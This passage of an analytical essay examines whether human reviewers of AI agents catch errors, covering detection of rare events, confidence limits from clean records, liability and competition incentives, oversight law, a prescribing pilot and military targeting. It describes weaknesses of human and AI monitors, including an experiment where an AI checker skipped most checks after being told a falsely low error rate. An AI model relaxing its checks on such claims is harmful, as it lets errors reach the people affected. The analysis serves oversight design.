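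The setting may explain part of the difference, since the radiologists knew the laboratory session was a study. But Evans and colleagues argue that the radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients seemed real.

The main cause appears to be that people want more evidence before they raise an alarm. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one (Hedges' g = −1.80, 95% confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46). Their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change (g = 0.13, −0.11 to 0.37). Professionals and novices did not reliably differ.

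This shift makes sense if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, because a doubtful item is probably harmless when harmful ones are rare. It does damage when a miss is far more harmful than a false alarm, as in the coding example.

The pooled figure may overstate the effect on people who review agents. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which suggests that some studies with weak results were never published. The shift was also larger when people learned after each search whether they had been right, and reviewers of agents seldom find out so quickly. But the figure could also understate the effect, because most of the studies used targets that appeared 2% to 5% of the time, far more often than harmful commands in the coding example.

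The mobile game Airport Scanner provides data on much rarer targets. Its players search simulated X-rays of luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Mitroff and Biggs analysed the data in *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) and found that the detection rate closely followed the logarithm of an item's frequency, so each tenfold fall in frequency lowered the detection rate by roughly the same number of percentage points.

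The players saw plenty of illegal items overall but missed the kinds that hardly ever appeared. Reviewers may miss agents' rare faults in the same way. As developers fix the common faults, a larger share of the remaining ones will be kinds that a reviewer has never seen.

To see how this affects the decision rule, suppose each time the error rate falls tenfold, the engineer's catch rate falls by 15 percentage points and the loss from each error rises tenfold. The 15-point figure is invented.

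| Harmful commands | Loss from each | Catch rate | Harm prevented per command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $2,000 | 50% | $1.00 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $20,000 | 35% | $0.70 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $200,000 | 20% | $0.40 |

The agent is equally dangerous in every row, with an expected loss of $2.00 per command without review. By the last row, however, the engineer's reviews save less than the $0.60 they cost. Reviewers who raise fewer alarms also block fewer harmless commands, but this saves little because those blocks cost only $0.10 per command to begin with. A company in the last row would be right to stop the reviews, but it should replace them with another safeguard.

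Adding reviewers does not always reduce misses. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that combining several people's judgements usually reduced misses, but not when each person missed more than half of the targets. If three people each miss 60% of harmful commands independently, a majority vote misses about 65%. Letting any one of them block a command cuts the misses to 22%, but also blocks more harmless commands.

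The best way to help reviewers catch rare problems depends on why they miss them, which researchers still dispute. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls and regularly asked whether they had been thinking about the task. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. If they are right, shorter shifts might help a reviewer as much as flagging problems on weaker evidence.

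*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as stubborn. Planting known targets and telling people whether they caught them reduces misses, but less so for kinds of target that nobody planted. A company can plant only the failures it has thought of, so its reviewers may remain poor at catching others.

### The rule of three

A principal usually judges an agent by its record. If a fraction p of actions is harmful and the actions are independent, the chance of n harmless actions in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

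upper limit on p ≈ 3 ÷ n

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It is the same limit that applied to trials of overrides.

After 10,000 clean actions, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. At $20,000 per failure, the expected loss could still be as high as $6 per action. At that rate, an engineer who catches half of the harmful actions would save $3 per action, five times what the reviews cost. The company would need about 50,000 clean actions to show with the same confidence that the reviews no longer save more than they cost.

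An agent that makes one harmful mistake per 10,000 commands on average has a 37% chance of completing 10,000 commands without one. At 200 commands a day, that takes ten working weeks, which is long enough to convince most people that the agent is safe. Collecting 50,000 commands without a harmful mistake would take about a year, by which time the developer will probably have replaced the model.

The $6 limit is a worst case, and a principal who always planned for the worst case would rarely delegate anything. But the best guess can also favour review. If the company starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely, 10,000 clean actions bring its estimate down to about 1 in 10,000. The expected loss is then $2 per action, so the engineer is still worth paying $1.00 for. A company with good evidence from elsewhere could reasonably start with a lower estimate. For example, the agent's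 developer might see 50,000 actions in minutes, although its other customers may use the agent for safer work.

An action also counts as clean only if somebody would have noticed any harm it did. If people notice half of the harmful actions, the limit doubles to 6 ÷ n. A record of small tasks is also weak evidence about larger ones, which is a problem when the company wants to use it to justify giving the agent more access.

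*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) applies the same rule to people who check AI drafts. In one example, an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to fix, and 600 minutes to deal with if it gets out. Checking saves time only when more than 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or about 0.85%, of drafts contain an error. Establishing that an AI's error rate is lower than this takes 352 audits that find no errors.

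In Lijo's model, improving the AI at first saves checking time without reducing errors in the finished work. An ideal checker spends less time on a more reliable AI's drafts and stops when another minute of checking would no longer be worthwhile. As a result, 0.85% of drafts go out with an error whether the AI gets 5% or 30% of them wrong. The finished work improves only once the AI's own error rate drops below 0.85%.

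Overestimating an AI's reliability does more damage than underestimating it. In the same example, a checker who thinks the error rate is a tenth of its true value loses up to 33.5 minutes per draft, including losses from uncaught errors, while one who thinks it is ten times its true value loses about 7 minutes.

Lijo tested the danger of excessive trust by using an AI model as the checker. Thirty percent of the drafts contained a wrong figure. Given the true error rate, the checker let none of them through. When its instructions gave the rate as 3%, it skipped checking in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Warning it to treat the stated record as unverified made no clear difference. The experiment used one model whose instructions spelled out the costs, so it is not evidence about people, but some companies now use AI models as checkers.

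### When somebody else bears the loss

A company that counts only its own losses may, as in the earlier example, remove a reviewer who is worth keeping. Let s be the share of the loss that falls on the company. It keeps the reviewer if

s × p × d × L > (1 − p) × f × C + k

The agent in the earlier example makes one harmful mistake in 10,000 commands, and each mistake costs $20,000. The engineer prevents $1.00 of harm per command and costs $0.60. If the company bears 30% of the loss, the engineer saves the company $0.30 per command, so the company removes the check. The company then gains $0.30 per command, everybody else loses $0.70, and society is $0.40 worse off. The company would need to bear more than 60% of the loss to keep the engineer.

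More capable agents may reduce s, the share of a loss that the company bears. A start-up with $5 million in assets can lose at most $5 million, so it bears all of a $1 million loss but only 2.5% of a $200 million one. If agents become able to cause very large losses, the companies with the fewest assets will have the weakest reason to pay for review. Liability rules and compulsory insurance can raise the share that a company has to bear.

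Competition can lead a company to remove a reviewer it would otherwise keep. Suppose an established company bears 70% of the loss, so an engineer who reviews commands is worth $0.70 per command to it. The engineer costs $0.60, so the company keeps the reviews. A rival that bears less of the loss stops its own reviews and uses the savings to charge less or deliver sooner. The established company, which earns $2 per command, then loses a tenth of its orders, or $0.20 for each command it used to sell. If dropping the reviews would win those orders back, keeping the engineer now costs $0.80, which is more than the engineer is worth, so the company drops the reviews.

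Competition can also favor keeping the reviewer, if customers bear enough of the loss and can tell which company checks its work. Suppose the company bears 30% of the loss, its customers 50% and strangers 20%. Review saves customers $0.50 per command and costs the company $0.30 after its own savings. The company can charge $0.40 more per command for reviewed work, leaving it and its customers each $0.10 better off than without review.

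This fails if customers cannot tell whether anyone reviewed the work. They would then have no reason to pay the extra $0.40, and a company that only pretended to review would make the most money. It also fails if much of the harm falls on strangers. If strangers bear half of the loss and customers bear 20%, review saves the company and its customers only $0.50 together. That is less than review costs, so no price would make both of them want it.

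Much of the disagreement between the erosion view and the relocation view is therefore about who gets hurt. The banks and aircraft makers in Lee's examples pay for their own serious failures or lose customers over them. Bengio and Hinton's warning fits better when failures harm people who never chose the product.

### Speed gains with and without review

The gain from dropping review is easiest to see where researchers have measured the same work with and without it. In 2025, OpenAI announced that AI models could complete the professional tasks in its GDPval benchmark "roughly 100x faster and 100x cheaper than industry experts". According to Lijo, the benchmark's own paper reports that when an expert reviews each GPT-5 output and redoes the failures, the work goes 1.12 to 1.39 times as fast as it does for an expert working alone.

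A better model would reduce the time experts spend redoing its work, but not the time they spend reading it. Lijo calculates that even if GPT-5 never made a mistake, review time alone would limit the speed-up to 3.6 times. The same limit is likely to apply to newer models if experts take as long to read each output. A company that stops reviewing avoids this limit, and its advantage grows as the AI gets faster and better.

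Software teams have already run into this limit. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) reports data collected in 2025 from more than 10,000 developers by Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams. Teams that used AI heavily completed 21% more tasks and merged 98% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. But each pull request took 91% longer to review, and the number of bugs rose by 9%.

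Some of the extra review time is probably spent waiting. If all of it were work, these teams would be spending nearly four times as many hours on review as before. The teams chose how much AI to use, so the figures do not prove that AI caused the changes.

A burst of extra output may not last, either. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites a study of 806 open-source projects that adopted the Cursor coding agent. The projects added 281% more lines of code in the first month, but the gain faded after two months.

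Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Of those who had reviewed code before AI tools arrived, 71% said their reviews had shifted towards larger questions such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. The relocation view predicts this kind of shift. But developers also reported that code changes had become larger and more numerous, and that authors took less responsibility for what they submitted. In some cases, this led to shallow or skipped reviews.

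Developers who used AI to help with reviews did not report less trouble keeping up. Developers with the heaviest loads may have been the first to try it, so this does not show that the AI was useless. Only 9% of those invited took the survey. One of the remedies developers rated most helpful was moving work back to the author of a change, for example by requiring a check before the change reaches the reviewer.

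### Closer looks at reviewers' behaviour

Public code projects record who reviewed what, so they provide evidence that does not depend on surveys or vendors. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined about 33,600 pull requests that agents had submitted to popular projects. It found no recorded review for 61% of them, and no visible human involvement in 84%. Some maintainers may have read the changes without leaving a comment.

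*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examined 11,429 reviews of agents' code by 400 repeat reviewers. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines, and they took 3.5 times as long to respond. Approval of human-written changes fell in the same projects over the same period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

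The study attributes the higher approval rate to habit under a growing workload. It rules out smaller changes as the cause because the typical change stayed the same size. But reviewers may have learned which tasks an agent does well and given it more of those, which would justify a higher approval rate. Comparing the share of bad changes that reviewers approved early on with the share they approved later would settle the question.

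Other data suggest that projects choose what to skip. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) looked at projects that accept some changes without review. These projects skipped review for 69% of agents' changes to tests, 41% of their changes that only reorganised code, and 25% of their bug fixes. For human-written changes, they skipped between 8% and 14% for every type. The share of agents' changes that nobody reviewed fell steadily over the period. Overall, agents' work still got less review than people's, but the gap was closing, which the erosion view would not predict.

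Volunteers run many of these projects and do not compete for customers. If their reviewers are becoming less careful, competition cannot be the only cause, and the volume of work alone may explain it. None of these studies compares companies facing strong competition with companies facing little, so the erosion view's claim that oversight falls fastest under competition remains untested.

### AI developers and AI reviewers

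AI developers compete intensely and can use their own agents without limit, so they may show where other software companies are heading. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*). Anthropic predicts that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it.

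These are companies' descriptions of themselves, and the share of code that AI writes does not measure how much of it people read. Statements by individual employees are more direct. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher wrote that people had still been reading the code about one model generation earlier, but that there was now no real choice but to have one AI model read another's output. Neither statement shows how common the practice is.

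Bodkin and colleagues also found that the amount of code in leading open-source AI projects had grown while human review comments per line had fallen. Comments are an imperfect measure of attention, since clean code needs fewer of them.

How much human review AI can replace depends partly on how many errors it catches. Shen and colleagues, two of whom work for a company that makes software for running AI reviews, had three Claude models review 90 changes to Django, a widely used web framework. All 90 had passed a standard set of tests, but 55 were wrong. The models accepted between 45% and 78% of the wrong changes, depending on the model and its effort setting.

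The task was hard because every wrong change had already passed one round of tests. For 32 of the 55, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the stricter tests checked, so the true miss rate could be lower. Even so, while Claude Code's automated check stopped 89% of obviously dangerous commands in Anthropic's test, an AI reviewer with that success rate may still miss about half of the subtle errors in finished code.

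The most expensive model in the experiment cost about nine cents per review, while fifteen minutes of the engineer's time costs $22.50. Under the decision rule, a company should add an AI reviewer at that price even if it catches little. Each error it catches lowers the marginal catch rate of the human who reads the same code afterwards. Better AI therefore threatens the human reviewer's job in two ways, by making fewer mistakes and by catching some of those that remain.

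Some executives go further and argue that volume alone rules out human review. *How to run a company* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Zach Maybury, the chief technology officer of the betting company DraftKings, told a conference, "We will never have enough humans to insert in all those loops." This is a good argument against having people approve every action, but they can still review a random sample. If they check 3,000 actions and find none harmful, then by the rule of three they can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 of the agent's actions is harmful, whether it takes a million actions a day or a billion. But a sample of that size offers little protection against a failure that happens once in a million actions and ruins the company. At the same conference, Diya Jolly of the accounting software company Xero was willing to give agents wide freedom where the outcome is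 easy to test, but found it much harder to remove people from decisions that need judgement.

Bodkin and colleagues propose spot-checking people's understanding as well as the agent's work. An independent auditor would pick a piece of AI research, and the people responsible would have to explain it without help from AI. If they could not, they would have to stop work on it until they could. If only one developer adopted these audits, it would face delays that its rivals avoid, while most of the benefit of safer AI would go to other people.

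## Whether law, liability and public pressure keep humans in place

A company that pays for careful review can lose business to rivals that skip it. A law that binds all the companies can remove that disadvantage, and liability can make a company pay for harm that would otherwise fall on strangers. Both keep some reviewers in place. But most current rules require a person to be present or able to step in, without requiring evidence that this person catches errors.

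### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act sets special duties for "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, lending and policing. Article 14 obliges the developer of such a system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the wording as amended in July 2026, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
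- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse its output
- stop it safely

A human on the loop could satisfy these requirements for most systems, because nobody has to approve each decision in advance. Remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, is an exception. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities.

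Article 14 also sets no minimum for d, the share of harmful actions that a reviewer catches. Another article requires organisations using the system to choose overseers with competence, training and authority. According to *EU AI Act human oversight*, an unofficial guide, authority is the condition that organisations most often fail to meet. For example, a reviewer has little real authority if a manager examines every override as an exception.

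These duties will not apply until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. After the new dates, developers can generally keep selling a type of system that was already on the market without meeting the duties, as long as its design does not change significantly. How long this exemption lasts may depend on whether a new underlying model counts as a significant change, since some companies replace theirs several times a year.

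Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, is an older rule that already covers decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers in Brussels, describes the article as a general ban on such decisions, with exceptions such as explicit consent.

A company might try to avoid Article 22 by adding a human who signs whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in 2023, when it ruled that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

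The European Commission wants to change Article 22 to make automated decisions easier. In March 2026, the digital-rights group EDRi reported in its *Assessment of the first draft* that a compromise text circulating among the member states appeared to drop this change. The member states agreed on a negotiating position in October, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, so the existing rule remains in force.

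### Britain's looser rule

Britain's looser version of Article 22 took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* keeps tight restrictions on automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. A company can let software make other significant decisions, provided it tells people about the decision and lets them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

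This means a human reviews a decision only after it has been made, and only if the person affected asks. If software rejects 10,000 applicants and 2% of them object, the company has to review 200 cases. Applicants who don't suspect a mistake won't object, and neither will those who benefit from one, so objections are a poor way to find out how often the software is wrong.

The British law has a useful test for empty review. It treats a decision as fully automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement", so a signature on an unread file should not exempt a company from the safeguards. However, ministers can define what counts as meaningful, which could make the test stricter or weaker. The intelligence services already have a weaker test. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives nobody an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence the result, so a decision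 does not count as entirely automated if an official had that opportunity but never used it.

Evidence from recruitment suggests that the stricter rule did not ensure real human review either. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data-protection regulator, spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, before the law changed. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* concludes that many employers using automated recruitment were probably making decisions without meaningful human involvement. The employers took part voluntarily, so those with worse practices may have declined.

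The ICO's *Key findings* reports that some employers thought their tools supported human decisions, when the tools may have been making the decisions. These employers had therefore not put the required safeguards in place.

The ICO saw the greatest tension between efficiency and real human review when employers rejected applicants. In one of its examples, a company receives about 10,000 applications for 100 jobs. If a recruiter spent five minutes on each application, the work would take about 833 hours, or 21 working weeks. Employers use screening software to avoid that work, so requiring a human to take part in every rejection would remove much of the software's value to them.

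The regulator also wrote to 16 organisations that were likely to be automating such decisions. They have committed to acting on its recommendations, according to the ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026). That may lead to better notices and more human involvement, but nobody will know whether the reviewers correct mistakes unless the employers measure it.

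### What bank supervisors left out

Regulators may also leave new technology uncovered. Shaping Tomorrow's *After Human-in-the-Loop*, an analysis of trends in AI regulation, reports that US bank supervisors excluded generative and agentic AI from their guidance on model risk. It presents the exclusion as part of a quiet admission that human oversight cannot keep up with AI agents.

A footnote in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other bank regulators, confirms that generative and agentic AI are outside the guidance's scope. The reason it gives is that they are "novel and rapidly evolving"; it does not mention humans being unable to keep up. The footnote also says that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls on any system the guidance does not cover.

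The exclusion also removed less than it might seem to, because the guidance is not enforceable and does not require a person to approve each decision. It covers how banks test, document and monitor statistical models. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

Banks still have less specific advice about agents than about older models. The same document withdrew a 2021 statement on models used to comply with money-laundering rules, the area where U.S. Bank capped its alerts. The regulators plan to ask for information about generative and agentic AI, according to KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026). Until they give more specific advice, a bank's managers will largely decide how many of an agent's actions a person should check.

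### Utah's planned removal of approval

Utah's regulators have approved a plan to remove human approval in stages. In October 2026 the state began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) reports that the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

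The table applies the rule of three, with its 95% confidence, to the pilot's stages, on the assumption that the doctor finds no errors.

| Patients | What the doctor does | Limit on the error rate at the end of the stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription in advance | 3 ÷ 100 = 3% |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews every decision afterwards | 3 ÷ 500 = 0.6% |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

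After 100 cases without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%. At that rate, about 12 of the next 400 patients would receive an unsuitable prescription before a doctor saw it. That may be acceptable if the likely result is irritated skin and the patient can stop using the cream, but not if the drug can do permanent damage in one dose. The short list of treatments is therefore as important to the plan as the doctor.

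Reaching the hundredth patient is not in itself evidence of safety. One error among the first 100 prescriptions would raise the limit to about 4.7%, and one among the first 500 would raise it to about 0.9%. If the doctor finds no errors but would notice only half of them, the limits double to 6% and 1.2%. To find out how many errors the doctor misses, the company could have another doctor prescribe for some patients without seeing the AI's choice. It could also follow up with patients, since an allergic reaction might reveal a mistake that both the AI and the doctor made.

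The limit on the overall error rate can hide a danger to a small group. Suppose ten of the first 100 patients have a condition that makes some of the treatments unsafe. Ten cases without an error are consistent with an error rate of up to 26% for those patients. Even after 50 such cases, the limit is about 6%. Keeping prior approval for that group would be safer than moving everyone to the next stage together.

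The first change, after the hundredth patient, makes treatment faster, but the doctor still reads every case. The doctor's workload falls only with the second change, after the 500th patient. If a review takes two minutes and the doctor's time costs $150 an hour, each review costs $5. Suppose the doctor would catch 80% of errors and the error rate is at the 0.6% limit. Reviewing every case is then worth the cost only if catching an unsuitable prescription prevents more than about $1,000 of harm. Moving to sampling could be reasonable for cheap creams with mild side effects.

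Sampling is much worse at detecting a sudden change. Suppose the AI treats 1,000 patients a week, the doctor checks 30 of them, and a software update raises the error rate to 1%. The doctor would have only a 26% chance of seeing an error in the first week, and would need about ten weeks to reach a 95% chance. By then, about 100 patients would have received a wrong prescription. A sensible plan would have the doctor check every case again after an update or any serious error.

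Utah's plan resembles a recommendation in the *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). To study AI's effects on mental health, the paper recommends real-world trials with a "cautious, graduated rollout", as in clinical trials. Both let more people use a system as evidence accumulates, instead of treating approval as a single decision.

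The Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, lists human oversight as one of ten principles for AI agents. Others include giving an agent as little access as possible, keeping records that someone can audit, and making sure people can interrupt it. These principles could make it safer to relax approvals as an agent proves reliable. In Utah's pilot, for example, a short list of treatments limits what the AI can do, and later review depends on good records. But the Consensus is a scientific agreement with no legal force, whereas Utah could make its stages a condition of running the pilot.

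### Reviewers who take the blame

Liability gives a company a reason to prevent harm, but can also give it a reason to employ somebody to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this role after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The human operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Operators who believed the valve was shut made the accident worse and took much of the blame. They had formal control of the plant but lacked the information they needed to use it.

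An Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone, and they also faulted Uber for doing too little about the inattention that automation encourages. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, but the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver had real control and could have braked, but the job required hours of watching a car that almost never required intervention.

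Liability can favour having a person sign off on decisions without carefully reviewing them. Suppose an automated decision exposes a company to $1.00 of expected legal costs. If a person signs it, the company's share falls to $0.40, because a court puts some of the blame on the signer. A glance and a signature cost $0.05, while careful review would cost $0.45 and halve the number of errors.

| | Legal cost if a signature shifts blame | Total cost | Legal cost if it does not | Total cost |
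|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | $1.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Glance and signature | $0.40 | $0.45 | $1.00 | $1.05 |
| Careful review | $0.20 | $0.65 | $0.50 | $0.95 |

A company that can shift blame to whoever signs off on an AI's decision saves the most money by paying for a signature that prevents no harm. Making the company pay for the harm regardless of who signed would make careful review the cheapest choice. This rule would give the company a reason to prevent harm, but it would not always keep a human reviewer in place, since an automated check might prevent more errors for less money.

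*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how responsible people feel when software narrows their choices. 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each emergency had six possible actions, and the software could block some of those it classed as unsafe. Depending on their group, participants could choose from six, four, two or only one, or reject them all. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash.

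People with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than people in the other groups. They also made the most accurate decisions in the first nine emergencies, but the experiment's design largely guaranteed this. The software always left a correct action available, so people with one option only had to accept it. Across all groups, people rejected every option in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because doing nothing could not save the drone.

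People felt about as responsible with two options as with six. Faas and colleagues warn that a designer could exploit this with a pseudo-choice, which makes overseers feel responsible but gives them no useful way to intervene. They argue that such a choice should not count as oversight under the AI Act. If it did, a company could get someone willing to take the blame by adding one bad option beside the software's recommendation.

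The experiment measured how people judged themselves after a harmless simulation. It did not test whether an employer or a court would blame them, and the participants were not professional operators. If the result holds at work, an operator with only one option may reasonably feel like a bystander, even though the company still records that operator as the person who decided.

### What public pressure can reach

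People do not always want a human to decide. The ICO's research on public attitudes found that people were generally comfortable with software that filters CVs, but warier of online behavioural assessments. Public pressure may therefore help keep human reviewers in place for some decisions but do little to keep them for others where errors matter just as much.

Public pressure mainly affects what outsiders can see, so a company may satisfy its critics after a scandal by announcing that a person will approve every decision. In company surveys, promises to keep human approval rose sharply between July and August 2026, but plans to spend more on human review did not. Bail judges facing an election became more likely to follow recommendations to detain people, but this hardly affected misconduct.

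Pressure is most useful when outsiders learn details of the reviewer's work. Without the allegation that its doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each review, Cigna could more easily have answered its critics by pointing out that doctors had signed the denials.

### Military targeting

Law, liability and public pressure are least able to keep humans in place in military targeting. A wrong strike cannot be undone, and the people it kills never agreed to the system's use. Victims usually cannot sue the attacker. Secrecy keeps the details from the public, and commanders may fear that slower decisions will get people on their own side killed. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes.

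The US-Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February 2026. Maven, an AI-enabled system from the software company Palantir, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

The cause remains in dispute. Press reports, citing US officials, blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

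Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, June 2026). A human may have approved the strike without adding anything to what the software and its data had already determined.

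The number of strikes does not show whether people considered them properly, because the public does not know how the work was divided. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, too fast for a single officer to have examined each one with care. Twenty teams working in parallel would have had about 29 minutes per target. Planners may also have examined many targets before the war began.

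More time would not have been enough if the intelligence was out of date. An officer who spends half an hour checking a target against the same old record the software used is likely to reach the same conclusion. To catch the mistake, the officer would need a recent image or a report from somebody who knew the building was a school. The officer would also need the authority to stop the strike and reason to expect that commanders would support the decision.

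In a formal human decision, a person gave the approval that the procedure required. In a considered decision, that person also had independent evidence and enough time to examine it, and would have refused if the evidence had been different. Only a considered decision can reduce the number of wrong strikes, but a formal one is enough for an official to say truthfully that a human decided.

Investigators could tell the two apart if they had records of what the approver saw, how long the review took, and how many proposed targets the approver had refused. The reported warnings matter especially. If somebody recognised the danger but lacked the power to stop the strike, the failure was more in the chain of command than in human attention. If nobody with authority ever received the warnings, a longer review by the approver might have changed nothing.

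### Requiring evidence of performance

So far, the rules do more to keep a human reviewer in place than to make sure the reviewer does the job well, largely because presence is easier to check. An inspector can confirm within minutes that a system has a stop button. Article 14 also requires overseers to remain aware of their tendency to trust AI too much and to decide when to override it, as *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes, but no document can show that they do.

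The US bank guidance gives a better description of a useful checker, although it concerns people who examine models rather than individual decisions. Under the guidance, these people need the expertise to criticise a model, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get changes made. An insurer's doctor who cannot refuse a batch, or an officer who sees only the software's evidence, would not meet that description, even if the law treated them as the decision-maker.

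A regulator could go further and measure the reviewer's catch rate. For example, it could require a company to plant 100 wrong decisions among the reviewer's normal cases and, before they did harm, withdraw any that the reviewer approved. If the reviewer caught 14, the true rate would probably be between 8% and 22%. If the reviewer caught 50, it would probably be between 40% and 60%. In the earlier coding example, a reviewer had to catch about 30% of harmful commands to be worth the cost, so either result would be enough to tell whether the reviewer met that threshold.

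The results would apply only to the kinds of mistake the regulator thought to plant, and a reviewer who recognised the test might work harder during it. Armies could run similar tests in exercises, with a school or hospital hidden among the proposed targets. A company or army that failed could then either give its reviewers more time and information or admit that it has to rely on a different safeguard.

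## What happens after the reviewer is gone

A company that replaces its reviewers with another safeguard no longer pays k, the cost of checking each action, but it loses benefits that the decision rule doesn't count. Reviewers record the system's errors, keep their skills up, and can give people who supply information a reason to be honest. They may also make different mistakes from the AI. Checking a small random sample of cases preserves some of these benefits better than others.

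### Lost evidence

When a reviewer corrects a decision, the company learns that the system was wrong. Without the reviewer, it learns this only if somebody complains or the damage becomes obvious. Suppose an insurer's software decides 10,000 claims a month and wrongly refuses 200 of them. If patients appeal one in ten of those refusals, the insurer hears about 20 errors and may estimate the error rate at 0.2% when it is 2%.

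The insurer can recover the missing evidence by giving a doctor 500 randomly chosen claims a month to decide without seeing the software's answers. If the doctor finds 10 wrong refusals, the estimated error rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 3.6%, or roughly 100 to 360 wrong refusals a month across all 10,000 claims. At ten minutes per claim, the sample takes about 83 hours, while checking every claim would take about 1,667.

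The insurer has to choose claims for review at random. A doctor who checks only the claims with the highest risk scores will find more errors per hour, but will learn nothing about the errors the score misses. The insurer could send every high-scoring claim to a doctor, along with a random 5% of the rest. Each error found in that 5% would represent about 20 errors among all the low-scoring claims.

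The doctor will miss some errors too, so the estimate may be too low. A second doctor who checks the same 500 claims independently can show by how much. Suppose the first doctor finds 8 wrong refusals, the second finds 6, and 4 are on both lists. The second doctor found half of the first doctor's 8, which suggests a catch rate of about 50%. The second doctor's 6 would then come from a total of about 12:

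estimated total = 8 × 6 ÷ 4 = 12

Together the doctors found 10 different errors, so about two remain. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish live in a lake. The result is rough with so few errors, and the insurer would do better to combine several months of data. The estimate will still be too low if some errors are hard for any doctor to see, because both doctors will miss them.

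Reviewing a sample of decisions is much better for measuring harm than for preventing it. The doctor in the example can correct about 10 of the 200 wrong refusals, and the other 190 patients benefit only if the insurer acts on what it learns from the review.

### Lost skill

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". As a machine takes over more of the work, its operators get less practice, so they are least prepared to step in when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the same applies to AI agents, because the problems left for people are rare ones that demand skill and close familiarity with the work.

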